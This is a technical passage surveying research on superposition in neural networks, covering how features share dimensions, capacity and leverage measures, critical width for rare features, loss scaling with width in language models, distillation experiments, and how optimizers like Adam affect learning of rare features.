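As k rises from 5 to 21, the range of importances at which features share dimensions widens from 0.5–1 to 0.14–1.36, but the fourth feature's importance, 0.1, is still below it. That feature begins to share only when k exceeds 29, which corresponds to a frequency below about 0.06. As k grows without limit, the capacity of each sharing feature approaches vᵢ/λ, with λ = 1.6, so the fourth feature never gets more than a sixteenth of a dimension. Greater sparsity mostly shifts capacity to features of middling importance from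 those that are slightly more important.

### Features that differ in frequency

All features in this model have the same kurtosis, so the model describes what happens when every feature becomes sparser at once, not how dimensions are divided between rare and common features. Fixing the variance at 1 also hides the effect of frequency, because a feature whose frequency drops from 0.1 to 0.001 must become ten times as strong when active to keep the same variance. There is no reason to expect this of rare concepts in text.

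The derivation still works if each feature has its own kurtosis. Suppose that feature i is 1 or −1 when active and zero otherwise, with frequency pᵢ, and that the target contains aᵢxᵢ². Rescaling the feature to a variance of 1 gives it an importance of aᵢpᵢ and a kurtosis of 1/pᵢ. For frequencies below 1/3, the network then ignores the feature if aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is below 2λ and gives it a dedicated dimension if aᵢpᵢ is above λ. Otherwise

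Cᵢ = pᵢ (aᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/λ − 2)/(1 − 3pᵢ).

When a feature is rare, its exact frequency hardly affects the condition for ignoring it, but does affect how much of a dimension it gets. With aᵢ equal to 6λ, the feature gets a whole dimension at a frequency of 0.2, about 0.49 of one at 0.1, 0.04 at 0.01 and 0.004 at 0.001. This agrees with the result for the opposed pair. The quadratic model has no counterpart to the collapse of the pentagon, because it can divide capacity into arbitrarily small pieces.

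These results also concern computation rather than storage. The network outputs one number and never has to reconstruct individual features, whereas the model of Elhage and colleagues has to reconstruct each one. A layer in a language model plausibly has to do some computation and some storage.

### Other activation functions

To test how well the solution generalizes, Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of model with three activation functions: the square, the ReLU and the GeLU (a smooth version of the ReLU). In the computing model, they changed the function in both the target and the network. They used six features, varied the importance of one feature and the sparsity of all six, and measured the capacity that the one feature received.

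The computing model behaved in much the same way with all three functions. At low kurtosis, a feature's capacity jumped from 0 to 1 as its importance increased, while at high kurtosis it passed through intermediate values. This supports the general account, although a test with six features is very small.

In the storage model, capacity stayed close to 1/2, the value for an opposed pair, over a large range of importances instead of rising smoothly. A storage model has to return both features in the pair at full strength, so both vectors need a length near 1, which fixes their capacities at 1/2 each. In the quadratic model, by contrast, a feature with less capacity has a shorter vector.

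Scherlis and colleagues define a block as a group of features that overlap with one another but are at right angles to everything outside the group. They prove that whenever capacities add up to the full width, the features fall into blocks, and the capacities within each block add up to a whole number of dimensions. Storage models tend to form many small blocks, such as pairs, while the quadratic model puts all the features that share space into one large block. In a network with small blocks, a suitable rotation would leave each neuron responding to only a few features, which would make the network easier to interpret.

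Very important features are also represented differently in the two tasks. With six features in three dimensions, the quadratic model always gives a feature its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as the others, however sparse the data are. In the storage model, a feature could still share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This is probably because, if one feature takes a whole dimension, the other five must fit in two dimensions, which hold only four features in opposed pairs. The boundary from the two-feature case implies that a feature 100 times as important as the others should still join a pair when the frequency is below about 0.02. The effect disappeared with six features in five dimensions, where only one pair is necessary and two less important features can form it.

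A mixture of experts divides a layer's dimensions among several small subnetworks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each input to a few of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues that a feature in such a network competes for capacity only with features that the router sends to the same expert. This reduces interference, but it did not improve performance in the toy models. With 100 equally important features, an undivided layer of 20 dimensions had a lower loss at every sparsity than the same 20 dimensions split among 4, 10 or 20 experts, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

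### Better measures of shared space

The capacities of French, recipe and wine added up to only 1.85, even though their directions span both dimensions. The total is 0.15 short of 2 because each feature was read along its own direction, which is not always best. Tilting the readout for French away from wine, from (1, 0) to about (1, −0.29), reduces the interference. The readout then picks up a little of recipe but much less of wine, and the sum of the squared overlaps falls from 0.36 to 0.22.

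An alternative measure, which Scherlis and colleagues mention in an appendix, allows for this. Statisticians call it leverage, and it is defined as hᵢ = Wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wᵢ. The three features have leverages of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50, which add up to 2. Leverages always add up to the number of dimensions if the feature directions span the space. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses leverage to calculate the least interference that any linear readout can achieve for a given feature, which is 1/hᵢ − 1. This minimum makes it possible to distinguish a poor readout from an arrangement of directions that no linear readout could handle well.

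*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) expresses capacity through the matrix F = WWᵀ. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how crowded its direction is by summing the squared overlaps of all features with it. A feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the average crowding of the directions it occupies, weighted by the share of its squared length along each. In the example, the wine direction has an eigenvalue of 2 and the perpendicular direction has an eigenvalue of 1. French has 36% of its squared length along the wine direction, so its average crowding is 1.36 and its capacity is 1/1.36, or 0.74 as before.

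This form shows which features compete, because components of two features interfere only if they lie in the same eigenspace, the set of directions with a common eigenvalue. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane with an eigenvalue of 3/2, so each has a capacity of 2/3. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis, which has an eigenvalue of 2, so each has a capacity of 1/2.

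They also prove that if capacities add up to the full width, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. A feature's capacity can never exceed its leverage, and leverages add up to the width, so if capacities do too, the two must be equal for every feature. They are equal only when all the directions a feature occupies are equally crowded, which means that the feature lies in a single eigenspace. The features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame, an arrangement that covers all directions evenly, such as a triangle or a pentagon.

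Trained storage models come close to this condition. Ivanov and colleagues did 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, and the capacities added up to approximately the width throughout. At high sparsity the total fell slightly short, and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. The main runs gave all features the same frequency, so they show that training uses nearly all the available dimensions but not how it divides them among unequal features. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed the full total only in toy models.

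A feature can be read out accurately even when its capacity is small. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study whether a ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active when each feature is either on or off. In one example, a tight frame of 50 features in 25 dimensions, every feature has a capacity of 1/2 and every overlap between two features has size 1/7. By their theorem, a readout with a suitable bias is correct for every combination of up to three active features, and they give one combination of six for which it is also correct. For large tight frames with small overlaps, the readout is correct with high probability when the expected number of active features is small compared with m/log n, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. A guarantee for every combination allows far fewer active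 features, on the order of the square root of m.

All of these measures require the feature directions, which researchers do not know for a language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) therefore estimates the effective number of features in trained networks from the activations of a sparse autoencoder, by calculating how evenly activity spreads over the learned directions. Shi and colleagues report that when networks trained on inputs altered to fool them, this number rose on simple tasks with ample capacity and fell on complex tasks or in smaller networks. The estimate does not show how much space any particular concept receives, and errors in the autoencoder carry over to it.

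## Model width and the order in which rarer features enter

A layer in a language model may hold many thousands of features, with so many overlaps between them that it is enough to know the overlaps' statistics. Guo and colleagues applied this statistical approach to the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, using 10,000 features and varying the layer's width. They found that a wider layer represents more features and represents them more accurately, and that below a certain width some features have no direction.

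### Identical features with different outcomes

In the basic experiment, all features are equally important and have a frequency of 0.005, so 50 are active on an average input. When a feature is active, its strength is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. Every feature starts with a random vector of length 1, and training uses no weight decay and generates new inputs at every step.

In a narrow layer, some features' vectors keep a substantial and nearly equal length during training, while the rest shrink almost to zero. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups, so only the random starting directions and random samples can determine which features the model drops. Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 made no difference, so the missing features were not simply slow to appear.

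As the width increases, the first group grows until it contains every feature. Guo and colleagues call this a transition from partial to full representation. The critical width, m*, is the smallest width at which the vector lengths form a single cluster. The fraction of features represented rises continuously to 1. Even in the partial phase, the model always represented more features than it had dimensions, so it was using superposition while still leaving some features out.

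### Deriving the critical width

The threshold follows from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of keeping it.

If the model drops a feature, its loss on that feature equals the feature's variance. For a feature that is active with probability p and has strengths between 0 and 2, the variance is 4p/3 − p², or roughly 4p/3 if the feature is rare. At p = 0.005 the loss is 0.0066, whatever the model's width.

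If the model keeps the feature, the loss comes from interference. When there are many more features than dimensions, the average squared overlap between two directions is about 1/m, so the active features add noise with a variance of about 4E/(3m) to every readout. For E = 50, the standard deviation is 0.82 at a width of 100 and 0.26 at a width of 1,000.

On an average input, 9,950 of the 10,000 features are inactive, and any noise that passes the ReLU on one of them is an error. The bias has to be negative enough to remove nearly all of it. When features are numerous and sparse, the best bias is about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations below zero, where log is the natural logarithm. This comes to 3.3 standard deviations for E = 50. The same bias also lowers the readouts of active features. Longer vectors make up for part of this, but no single length can correct weak and strong activations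 at once. The error that remains gives

cost of keeping ≈ (2/3) p (E/m) log(n/E).

For E = 50, this is 0.0088 at a width of 100, which is more than the 0.0066 from dropping the feature. At a width of 1,000, it is only 0.0009.

The two costs are equal at m = ½ E log(n/E). However, each feature that the model keeps also adds noise to the readouts of all the others, which doubles the effective cost of the last few features. They enter only when the width reaches

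m* ≈ E log(n/E).

This extra noise also explains why the model represents some features but not others that are identical to them. Each additional feature it represents makes the others slightly less accurate, so in a narrow layer the loss is lowest when the model represents only some of them. Under the same approximation, the model represents about n × m/m* features, which is roughly 3,800 out of 10,000 for E = 50 and a width of 100.

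With 10,000 features, the formula gives a critical width m* of 10 × log(1,000) ≈ 69 when E is 10, and 50 × log(200) ≈ 265 when E is 50. These values are correct only up to an unknown constant factor of order one. The derivation produces a constant, which equals 1 for strengths between 0 and 2, but it isn't reliable. It implies that m* should rise when active strengths vary more, but m* fell in the trained models. For E = 50, Guo and colleagues count trained models with a width of 350 or more as fully representing their features, so the constant in that case is probably not far above 1.

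The critical width depends much more on the number of features active at once than on the total number of features. If the number of features doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 and each new feature is as common as the old ones, E doubles to 100 and the critical width doubles to about 530. If the number of features doubles but every feature becomes half as common, E stays at 50 and the critical width rises only from 265 to 300. By the same formula, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could represent a million equally common features as long as no more than about 530 were active on an average input.

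The same combination of E and n appears in compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Shi and colleagues cite a classical result that a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features exactly, if the directions are suitable and the decoder solves an optimization problem for each input. The guarantee that Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove for a ReLU readout, described earlier, has nearly the same form. Both results give conditions under which a given set of directions is readable. In trained models, a full set of directions stops giving the lowest loss at about the width where a simple readout would begin to fail.

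Well below the transition at m*, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to E and falls only slowly with width. Well above m*, the loss comes from interference. It falls as 1/m and grows roughly as E², because more active features mean both more readouts to get right and more noise on each.

### When some features are rarer than others

Guo and colleagues make the frequencies unequal by setting pᵢ proportional to i^(−ε), where i is the feature's frequency rank. In one of their main runs, ε is 0.2 and E is 10, so the most common feature has a frequency of about 0.005 and the rarest about 0.0008.

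As the width increases, features enter roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, so chance no longer decides which ones the model drops. All of these features are far too sparse for the exception described earlier, in which a bias replaces a feature that is almost always active. The critical width rises with ε because the last features to enter are rarer than average. However, the loss at a given width falls as ε rises, because the model can adapt its directions to the frequencies.

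It does so by giving common features more space. Guo and colleagues measure this by leverage, introduced in the previous section as an alternative to the capacity formula, after rescaling all vectors to length 1. A feature with higher leverage overlaps less with other features and so receives less noise. Their calculation for slightly unequal frequencies predicts that leverage increases with frequency. It did at every width they tested, but by less than predicted.

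In the earlier case of two opposed features, rarity was not a disadvantage because the ReLU removed any false readout of the rare feature. In the pentagon, the ReLU did not remove all false readouts of the rare feature, so its rarity was a disadvantage.

With thousands of features, some overlaps are positive and others negative, and the resulting noise sometimes pushes the readout of an absent feature above zero. A rare feature is absent from nearly every input, so it is almost always exposed to these false activations. Lowering p, the probability that the feature is present, hardly changes this exposure but reduces the benefit of representing the feature.

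For example, if E = 10 and the width is 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37. With the bias two standard deviations below zero, at −0.73, false activations add about 0.0008 to the loss of every represented feature. Ignoring a feature with a frequency of 0.005 adds 0.0067, so representing it is clearly better. But ignoring a feature with a frequency of 0.0001 adds only 0.00013, about a sixth of what its false activations would add.

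The rare feature can have a more negative bias of its own. If that bias is −1.1, or three standard deviations of the noise below zero, false activations add only 0.00003 to the loss. But more than half of the feature's true occurrences have a strength below 1.1. With a vector of length 1, the bias would normally erase these and make the rest come out too weak, which would remove most of the benefit of representing the feature. At a width of 1,000, the rare feature is worth representing because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.12, and a bias of −0.5 removes practically all false activations while erasing about a quarter of the true occurrences.

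On this reasoning, the width a feature needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A feature that occurs once in a thousand inputs needs a bias about 3.7 standard deviations of the noise below zero, and one that occurs once in a million needs about 5.3. To keep the bias the same for the rarer feature, the noise has to be about 30% smaller, which takes a layer about twice as wide. This rough estimate assumes unlimited training data. In practice, the data may contain too few examples of a one-in-a-million feature for the network to learn it, even if the layer is wide enough.

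The division between represented and unrepresented features also becomes less clear as frequencies become more unequal. The two groups remained distinct up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, vector lengths declined smoothly with rank, and there was no clear width at which every feature became represented. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, at the edge of the range where the transition is well defined. If concept frequencies have a similar exponent, representation in a real network may decline gradually from well-represented concepts to barely represented ones, with no cutoff.

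### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues studied almost the same model but controlled the amount of superposition through the optimizer's weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every vector by a fixed proportion at each training step. For negative values, they replaced the shrinking with a term that pulls the length of every vector toward 1. With 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, changing the weight decay could move the model from one extreme of superposition to the other across a wide range of frequency distributions.

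With strong weight decay, the model represents only about as many features as it has dimensions, mainly the most common ones, with little overlap. This is called weak superposition. With negative weight decay, the model represents every feature, and they all overlap, which is called strong superposition. Weak superposition differs from partial representation, though both leave out rare features. The partially representing models that Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay still represented more features than they had dimensions.

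Weight decay suppresses rare features in particular, as the earlier single-feature calculation showed. Two networks with the same width and training data can therefore represent different rare features if they use different amounts of weight decay, which engineers often choose for training stability.

The two regimes have different losses. In weak superposition, the represented features contribute almost nothing, and the loss is the total frequency of the features that the model has not learned, multiplied by their mean squared strength:

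L ≈ (4/3) Σ pᵢ, where the sum runs over the unlearned features.

Suppose 1,000 features follow Zipf's law and an average of one is active per input. A model that represents the 10 most common features has a loss of 0.81, and one that represents the 100 most common has a loss of 0.41. Making the model ten times wider only halves the loss because the rarer features account for so much of the total frequency. If frequency falls more steeply with rank i, as i^(−α) with α above 1, the loss in an ideal case falls with width m as m^(−(α−1)), but the loss doesn't follow a power law if the frequencies don't.

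In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature vectors. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the model's width, so the loss also falls as 1/m. The shape of the frequency distribution has little effect on this scaling. An exact 1/m law has an exponent of 1. In models with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01 when frequency fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when it followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 when it fell linearly.

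When the frequency distribution is very steep, with α above about 1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/m. The exponent is near 2(α − 1), so at α = 2 the loss falls roughly as 1/m². Liu and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the model reducing the errors on its most common features so far that the rare ones dominate the remaining loss. Only about m²/2 vectors can all keep their overlaps as small as 1/√m. In the trained models, the most common features came close to this arrangement, while the rarer ones had larger overlaps. The rule for the exponent was observed, not derived, and in models wide enough for all the features to fit within the m²/2 limit, the exponent rose less than the rule predicts.

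The two groups' results also differ on how the loss depends on the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found it roughly proportional to E at every setting of weight decay, whereas Guo and colleagues report a nearly quadratic increase once all features are represented. The results may apply to different ranges, because Liu's models had at most 7.5 active features on average, while the theory behind Guo's result assumes that many are active at once.

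### Vector length and frequency

The two papers report opposite relations between how common a represented feature is and how long its vector is. In the strong-superposition models of Liu and colleagues, the most common features tended to have vectors longer than 1, while the rarer ones tended to have vectors slightly shorter than 1. In the models of Guo and colleagues, more common represented features had shorter vectors.

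Guo and colleagues attribute their result to noise. A common feature has more space and a less noisy readout, so it needs only a weak bias. A rarer feature needs a more negative bias, and a longer vector restores some of the strength that this bias removes.

The difference may come from the training setup. Liu and colleagues produce strong superposition with a term that pulls every vector toward length 1. A rare feature contributes little to the loss, so this pull probably determines the length of its vector, while moving a common feature's vector away from length 1 can reduce the loss more. Guo and colleagues don't use this term, but they also use a flatter frequency distribution and more active features. Neither paper varies these differences one at a time, so the explanation is untested.

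The papers agree that common features overlap less with the rest, so overlap is a better guide than vector length to how much space a feature has. Of two represented features, the one with the longer vector is not necessarily better represented.

### Loss and width in language models

Liu and colleagues tested the 1/m prediction on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

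L = C/m^a + a constant.

The constant differs for each combination of model family and text collection, and covers everything that does not depend on model size, including the unpredictability of language. C and the exponent a are the same for all models. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, is 0.88 ± 0.06.

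These values are close to 1. Weak superposition would predict a much slower decline, because token frequencies have an exponent α near 1, which makes α − 1 close to zero. The overlaps between token vectors in the models' output matrices also fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy. Together with the earlier finding that every token has a vector of substantial length, this is fairly good evidence that the models represent their vocabulary in strong superposition. They do so without negative weight decay, possibly because m²/2 is far larger than the vocabulary. For a width of 4,000, m²/2 is 8 million, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

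The fitted exponent of 0.91 is weaker evidence that interference causes the decline in loss, because wider language models usually also have more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss also falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Parameter counts in the tested families grow roughly as m^2.5, where m is width, which implies that depth grows roughly as √m. A 1/m term from width combined with a 1/√m term from depth could produce a fitted exponent between 0.5 and 1, so 0.91 does not isolate the effect of width.

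Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the effects of width and depth by giving each its own term in their loss formula. They set both exponents to 1 in advance and fit only the coefficients, so a good fit shows that the data are compatible with the theory but does not measure the exponents. The Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes, and Liu and Gore consider their evidence for the width term less conclusive than their evidence for how loss falls with training time. The Chinchilla models vary more in shape and support the width term better. In the formula, when a model has the best shape for its parameter count, limited width accounts for twice as much of the remaining loss as limited depth.

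Shi and colleagues add that the overlap measurements cover only the output matrix and do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics.

The test is also limited for rare concepts because it treats tokens as the features, and any single rare feature barely affects the average loss. In the toy model, dropping a feature with a frequency of one in a million raises the total loss by about 0.0000013, far too little to alter a fitted curve. A language model could therefore follow the 1/m law closely and still lack directions for many rare concepts.

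### Narrow copies of a language model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used it to vary width while holding depth fixed. Their teacher, Pythia-410M, has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They trained five 24-layer students with widths from 128 to 1,024.

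They assume that a layer of width m can hold at most m/(p log(1/p)) features of frequency p, and that a student keeps the most important ones. This bound is the critical-width formula solved for the number of features. To apply it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the teacher's twelfth layer and found 28,665 directions in use, with an average of 218 active at a time. This gives a critical width of 218 × log(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065. For two other layers, it is 1,147 and 1,186.

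| Student width | Features that should not fit | Final loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

The loss here measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. It falls with width, as the theory predicts, but every student is narrower than the calculated critical width of 1,065, so the experiment doesn't test whether anything changes there. The critical width also cannot be an exact minimum if the 28,665 directions are real features, because the teacher already represents all of them in 1,024 dimensions. The count of directions also depends on the size of the autoencoder, and Sarkar and Deka tried only one size, with 32,768 available directions.

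Much of the loss does not come from missing features. The student as wide as the teacher still had a loss of 0.586, although the features it should lack have almost no importance. Sarkar and Deka treat this loss as a baseline that is the same at every width and attribute only the excess to dropped features. The excess makes up 56% of the loss at width 128 and 10% at width 768. A straight line relating predicted loss to observed loss then has an R² of 0.993, but it has two parameters fitted to only five data points, and a simple power law in width, which does not use a count of features, fits slightly better at 0.998. The narrowest student also has only 18 million parameters, compared with 405 million for the widest, so it has less capacity for computation as well as for storage.

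Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes for six concepts: whether a text is a question, is in French, contains code, or is about sports, law or medicine. By their formula, the student of width 128 should have lost 88% of the teacher's features, yet the probes could still detect all six concepts. Accuracy fell from 99.4% in the teacher to 98.9% in the student for French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, but rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for code. Their explanation is that hundreds of the autoencoder's directions support each broad concept, and enough of the important ones survive. The student's extra loss would then come from thousands of narrower features, each of which has very little effect on the average loss.

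One would expect this from the toy models, but the probes do not test it, because all six concepts are broad and common enough that Sarkar and Deka could collect 2,000 positive examples of each from an ordinary text collection. They leave for future work the more direct test of probing individual features to see whether they disappear in the predicted order as the student becomes narrower.

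## Learning speed and the number of examples

The calculations so far identify the arrangement of features with the lowest loss, but training may stop long before it reaches that arrangement. Training changes the weights in small steps, and a rare feature contributes to few of them. The data may also contain so few examples that storing them one by one lowers the training loss more than learning the features they have in common.

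### The learning curve of a single feature

In the simplest case, each feature has a weight of its own and nothing else affects it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, solve this case for a linear model with as many dimensions as features. Suppose the model multiplies a feature's strength by a weight s, which starts near zero and should reach 1. If active strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean square of the feature over all inputs is λ = p/3, and the error on it adds ½λ(1 − s)² to the loss. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. With a learning rate of η, s grows by ηλ(1 − s) per step, so after t steps

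s(t) = 1 − exp(−ηλt).

The weight covers half the distance in 0.69/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 208 steps for a feature with a frequency of 0.1 and 20,800 for one with a frequency of 0.001, so the number of steps is inversely proportional to the feature's frequency.

If each step uses one input, both features in this model reach half strength after about 21 occurrences. The rare feature takes more steps to learn only because it appears less often.

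If frequency falls with rank i as i^(−α), with α above 1, the model learns the features in order, starting with the most common, and the number it has learned grows as t^(1/α). Almost all of the loss comes from features it hasn't learned yet, and this loss falls as t^(−(α−1)/α). For α = 1.1 the exponent is only 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps. If the target values also shrink with rank, as i^(−b), the exponent rises to (α + 2b − 1)/α, because the rarer features then contribute less to the loss. Chen and colleagues trained models with 1,024 features and measured exponents that matched this formula.

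### Learning speed under superposition

Chen and colleagues then compressed the same 1,024 features into fewer dimensions, mostly 128, 256 or 512. Each feature had a random unit vector, and the model learned a square matrix that acted on the compressed input, followed by a readout with a bias and a ReLU. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t, regardless of the width or how steeply frequencies or targets declined. For α = 1.1, this exponent of about 1 is more than ten times the exponent without superposition.

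The compressed model also did not learn the features one after another. At one point in training, the model without superposition had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features and had barely started on the rest. The compressed model was making progress on all 1,024, and their individual losses fell together.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to mixing in the compressed model, where every feature passes through the same matrix and each entry therefore receives signals from both common and rare features. In the uncompressed model, each weight serves only one feature. When all targets are equal, scaling up the whole matrix brings every readout closer to its target, so a rare feature benefits even from inputs in which it is absent. A linear version of the calculation explains the shared speed, but the exponent of 1 has not yet been derived. The advantage is temporary because a compressed model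 eventually reaches a loss it cannot reduce further.

A more serious limitation for rare concepts is that the feature vectors were fixed and random, so training could not determine which features the model embedded. Even the rarest feature kept a vector of length 1, whereas training could shrink vectors almost to zero in the models of Guo and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues repeated the case with α = 1.1 and equal targets, this time letting the model adjust the vectors. The exponents were again close to 1: 1.08 at width 128 and 0.99 at widths 256 and 512. They report only the total loss for these runs. Ignoring the rarest half of the features completely would add about 0.011 to the loss, which is about as large as the total losses in that comparison. These runs therefore do not establish whether the rarest features kept their vectors.

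### How the optimizer changes the delay

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all weights, and common features limit how high that rate can be. In the single-feature example, the weight of a feature with frequency 0.1 reaches its target in one step at a learning rate of 30. At rates above 60, the weight overshoots by more at each step and never settles. At a rate of 30, the weight of a feature with frequency 0.0001 covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step.

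Language models are usually trained with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, which are the slopes of the loss with respect to the weight. A weight with small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. Sign descent simplifies Adam by moving every weight by the same amount and using the gradient only to decide whether to increase or decrease the weight.

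Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, compared gradient descent and Adam by training a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with each. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

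An experiment tested whether frequency was the cause, using an image dataset built to have the same imbalance. Half of the images belonged to ten classes with about 5,000 examples each, and the other half to about 10,000 classes with five examples each. Gradient descent learned the common half but made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. On the original dataset, with only the ten common classes, both methods brought the loss to zero. The gap between the methods on the imbalanced dataset appeared even when every step used the whole dataset, so it isn't caused by small batches missing the rare classes.

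Kunstner and colleagues also prove convergence rates for a simple case in which each class has a single input, orthogonal to the inputs of all other classes. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class of frequency p falls as 1/(pt), so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on p.

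A long-tailed class distribution does not always slow gradient descent. If all inputs are orthogonal, even within a class, the model learns each example separately and fits every class at the same speed. It fits common classes faster when examples within a class share features, because learning one example then helps it fit the others.

These experiments concern tokens and labels that the network has to output. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that hidden features may behave similarly, but they did not test this. One difference is that hidden features share weights, whereas each output token has its own row of weights.

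*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharing weights between tasks can change whether they are learned together or one at a time. In its example, the loss is x₁² + 0.1x₂² + 0.01x₃² + 0.001x₄², and the four terms represent four tasks of decreasing frequency. When each x was a separate weight, sign descent reduced all four terms at the same pace. When each x was a combination of all four weights, sign descent reduced the terms one after another. The most common unfinished task has the largest gradient, which determines the sign of the update to almost every weight, so the rarer tasks make little progress until that task is done. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

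In a model with 1,000 weights and two tasks, each with its own direction in weight space, the learning time of the rarer task grew roughly as 1/p under gradient descent. Under sign descent, it never exceeded about twice the learning time of the common task. Adam fell between the two, with a delay that grew more slowly than 1/p. In a small network trained with Adam on two tasks, one ten times as common as the other, the rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

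When there were more tasks than weights, with 10 weights and up to 100 tasks, some tasks never improved. Performance on others fell below chance because the common tasks moved the shared weights in the wrong direction for them. Adam therefore helps a network learn a rare feature sooner, but it does not guarantee that the network will represent that feature.

A more direct remedy is to give rare items extra weight in the loss. This improved gradient descent in experiments by Kunstner and colleagues, but it requires knowing which items are rare. For text, Liu and colleagues used each token's current loss as a proxy for rarity, reasoning that a network learns rare skills late and so has a higher loss on them. When they trained a small GPT-2 model for 10,000 steps, the weighting helped most if they applied it for only the first 2,000. Applying it for longer reduced the benefit or even slowed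 training, possibly because the loss is also high on tokens that are impossible to predict.

### Unfinished training can look like superposition

A feature that has had too little training can be absent, or it can have a vector of normal length that overlaps with others, just as in superposition. Bal (2026) ran into this problem in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* while reproducing the phase diagram of Elhage and colleagues.

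One of Bal's settings had 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions. Giving each feature its own dimension brings the loss to zero there, so superposition can't improve a fully trained model. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features at a sparsity of 0.95 and 82% at 0.99 had capacities between 0.1 and 0.9, which Bal defined as superposition. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

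Bal's explanation is that sparse features appear in few batches, so training rarely gets a signal to adjust their vectors. Vectors normally start in random directions that overlap, and training can separate two of them only when at least one of their features is active. That happens about a fifth as often at a sparsity of 0.99 as at 0.95.

A phase diagram that uses the same number of steps everywhere is therefore least reliable at its sparse end, where researchers expect to find superposition. In toy models, checking this with a longer run like the one by Guo and colleagues takes little compute. It is harder to tell whether training has finished when feature frequencies differ within a single model, because a flat loss curve shows mainly that the common features have stopped changing.

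### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea of frequency-ordered learning to everything a language model learns. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

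A network that has learned the first n skills incurs a fixed extra loss whenever a prediction requires another skill. If the frequency of use falls with a skill's rank i as i^(−α), the network's avoidable loss falls as n^(−(α−1)), as in weak superposition. For α = 2, the unlearned skills account for 5.8% of all uses once the network has learned the first 10 skills, and 0.6% once it has learned the first 100. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the loss averaged over thousands of skills follows a smooth power law.

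Michaud and colleagues consider three limits on n. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network. If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p, the loss falls with the number of steps as t^(−(α−1)/α). Chen and colleagues derive the same rate for features without superposition. If the network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls with the size of the dataset with the same exponent. Suppose α = 2 and the minimum is 1,000 examples. A dataset of one million examples then contains enough for the 24 most common skills, and a dataset 100 times larger contains enough for 246.

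A test of the model used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 1.4, and the network learned them roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

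Language models fit the all-or-nothing account of learning less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes token by token, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that this is because most predictions draw on several skills. But skills that develop gradually would produce the same pattern, so these curves do not confirm that learning is all or nothing.

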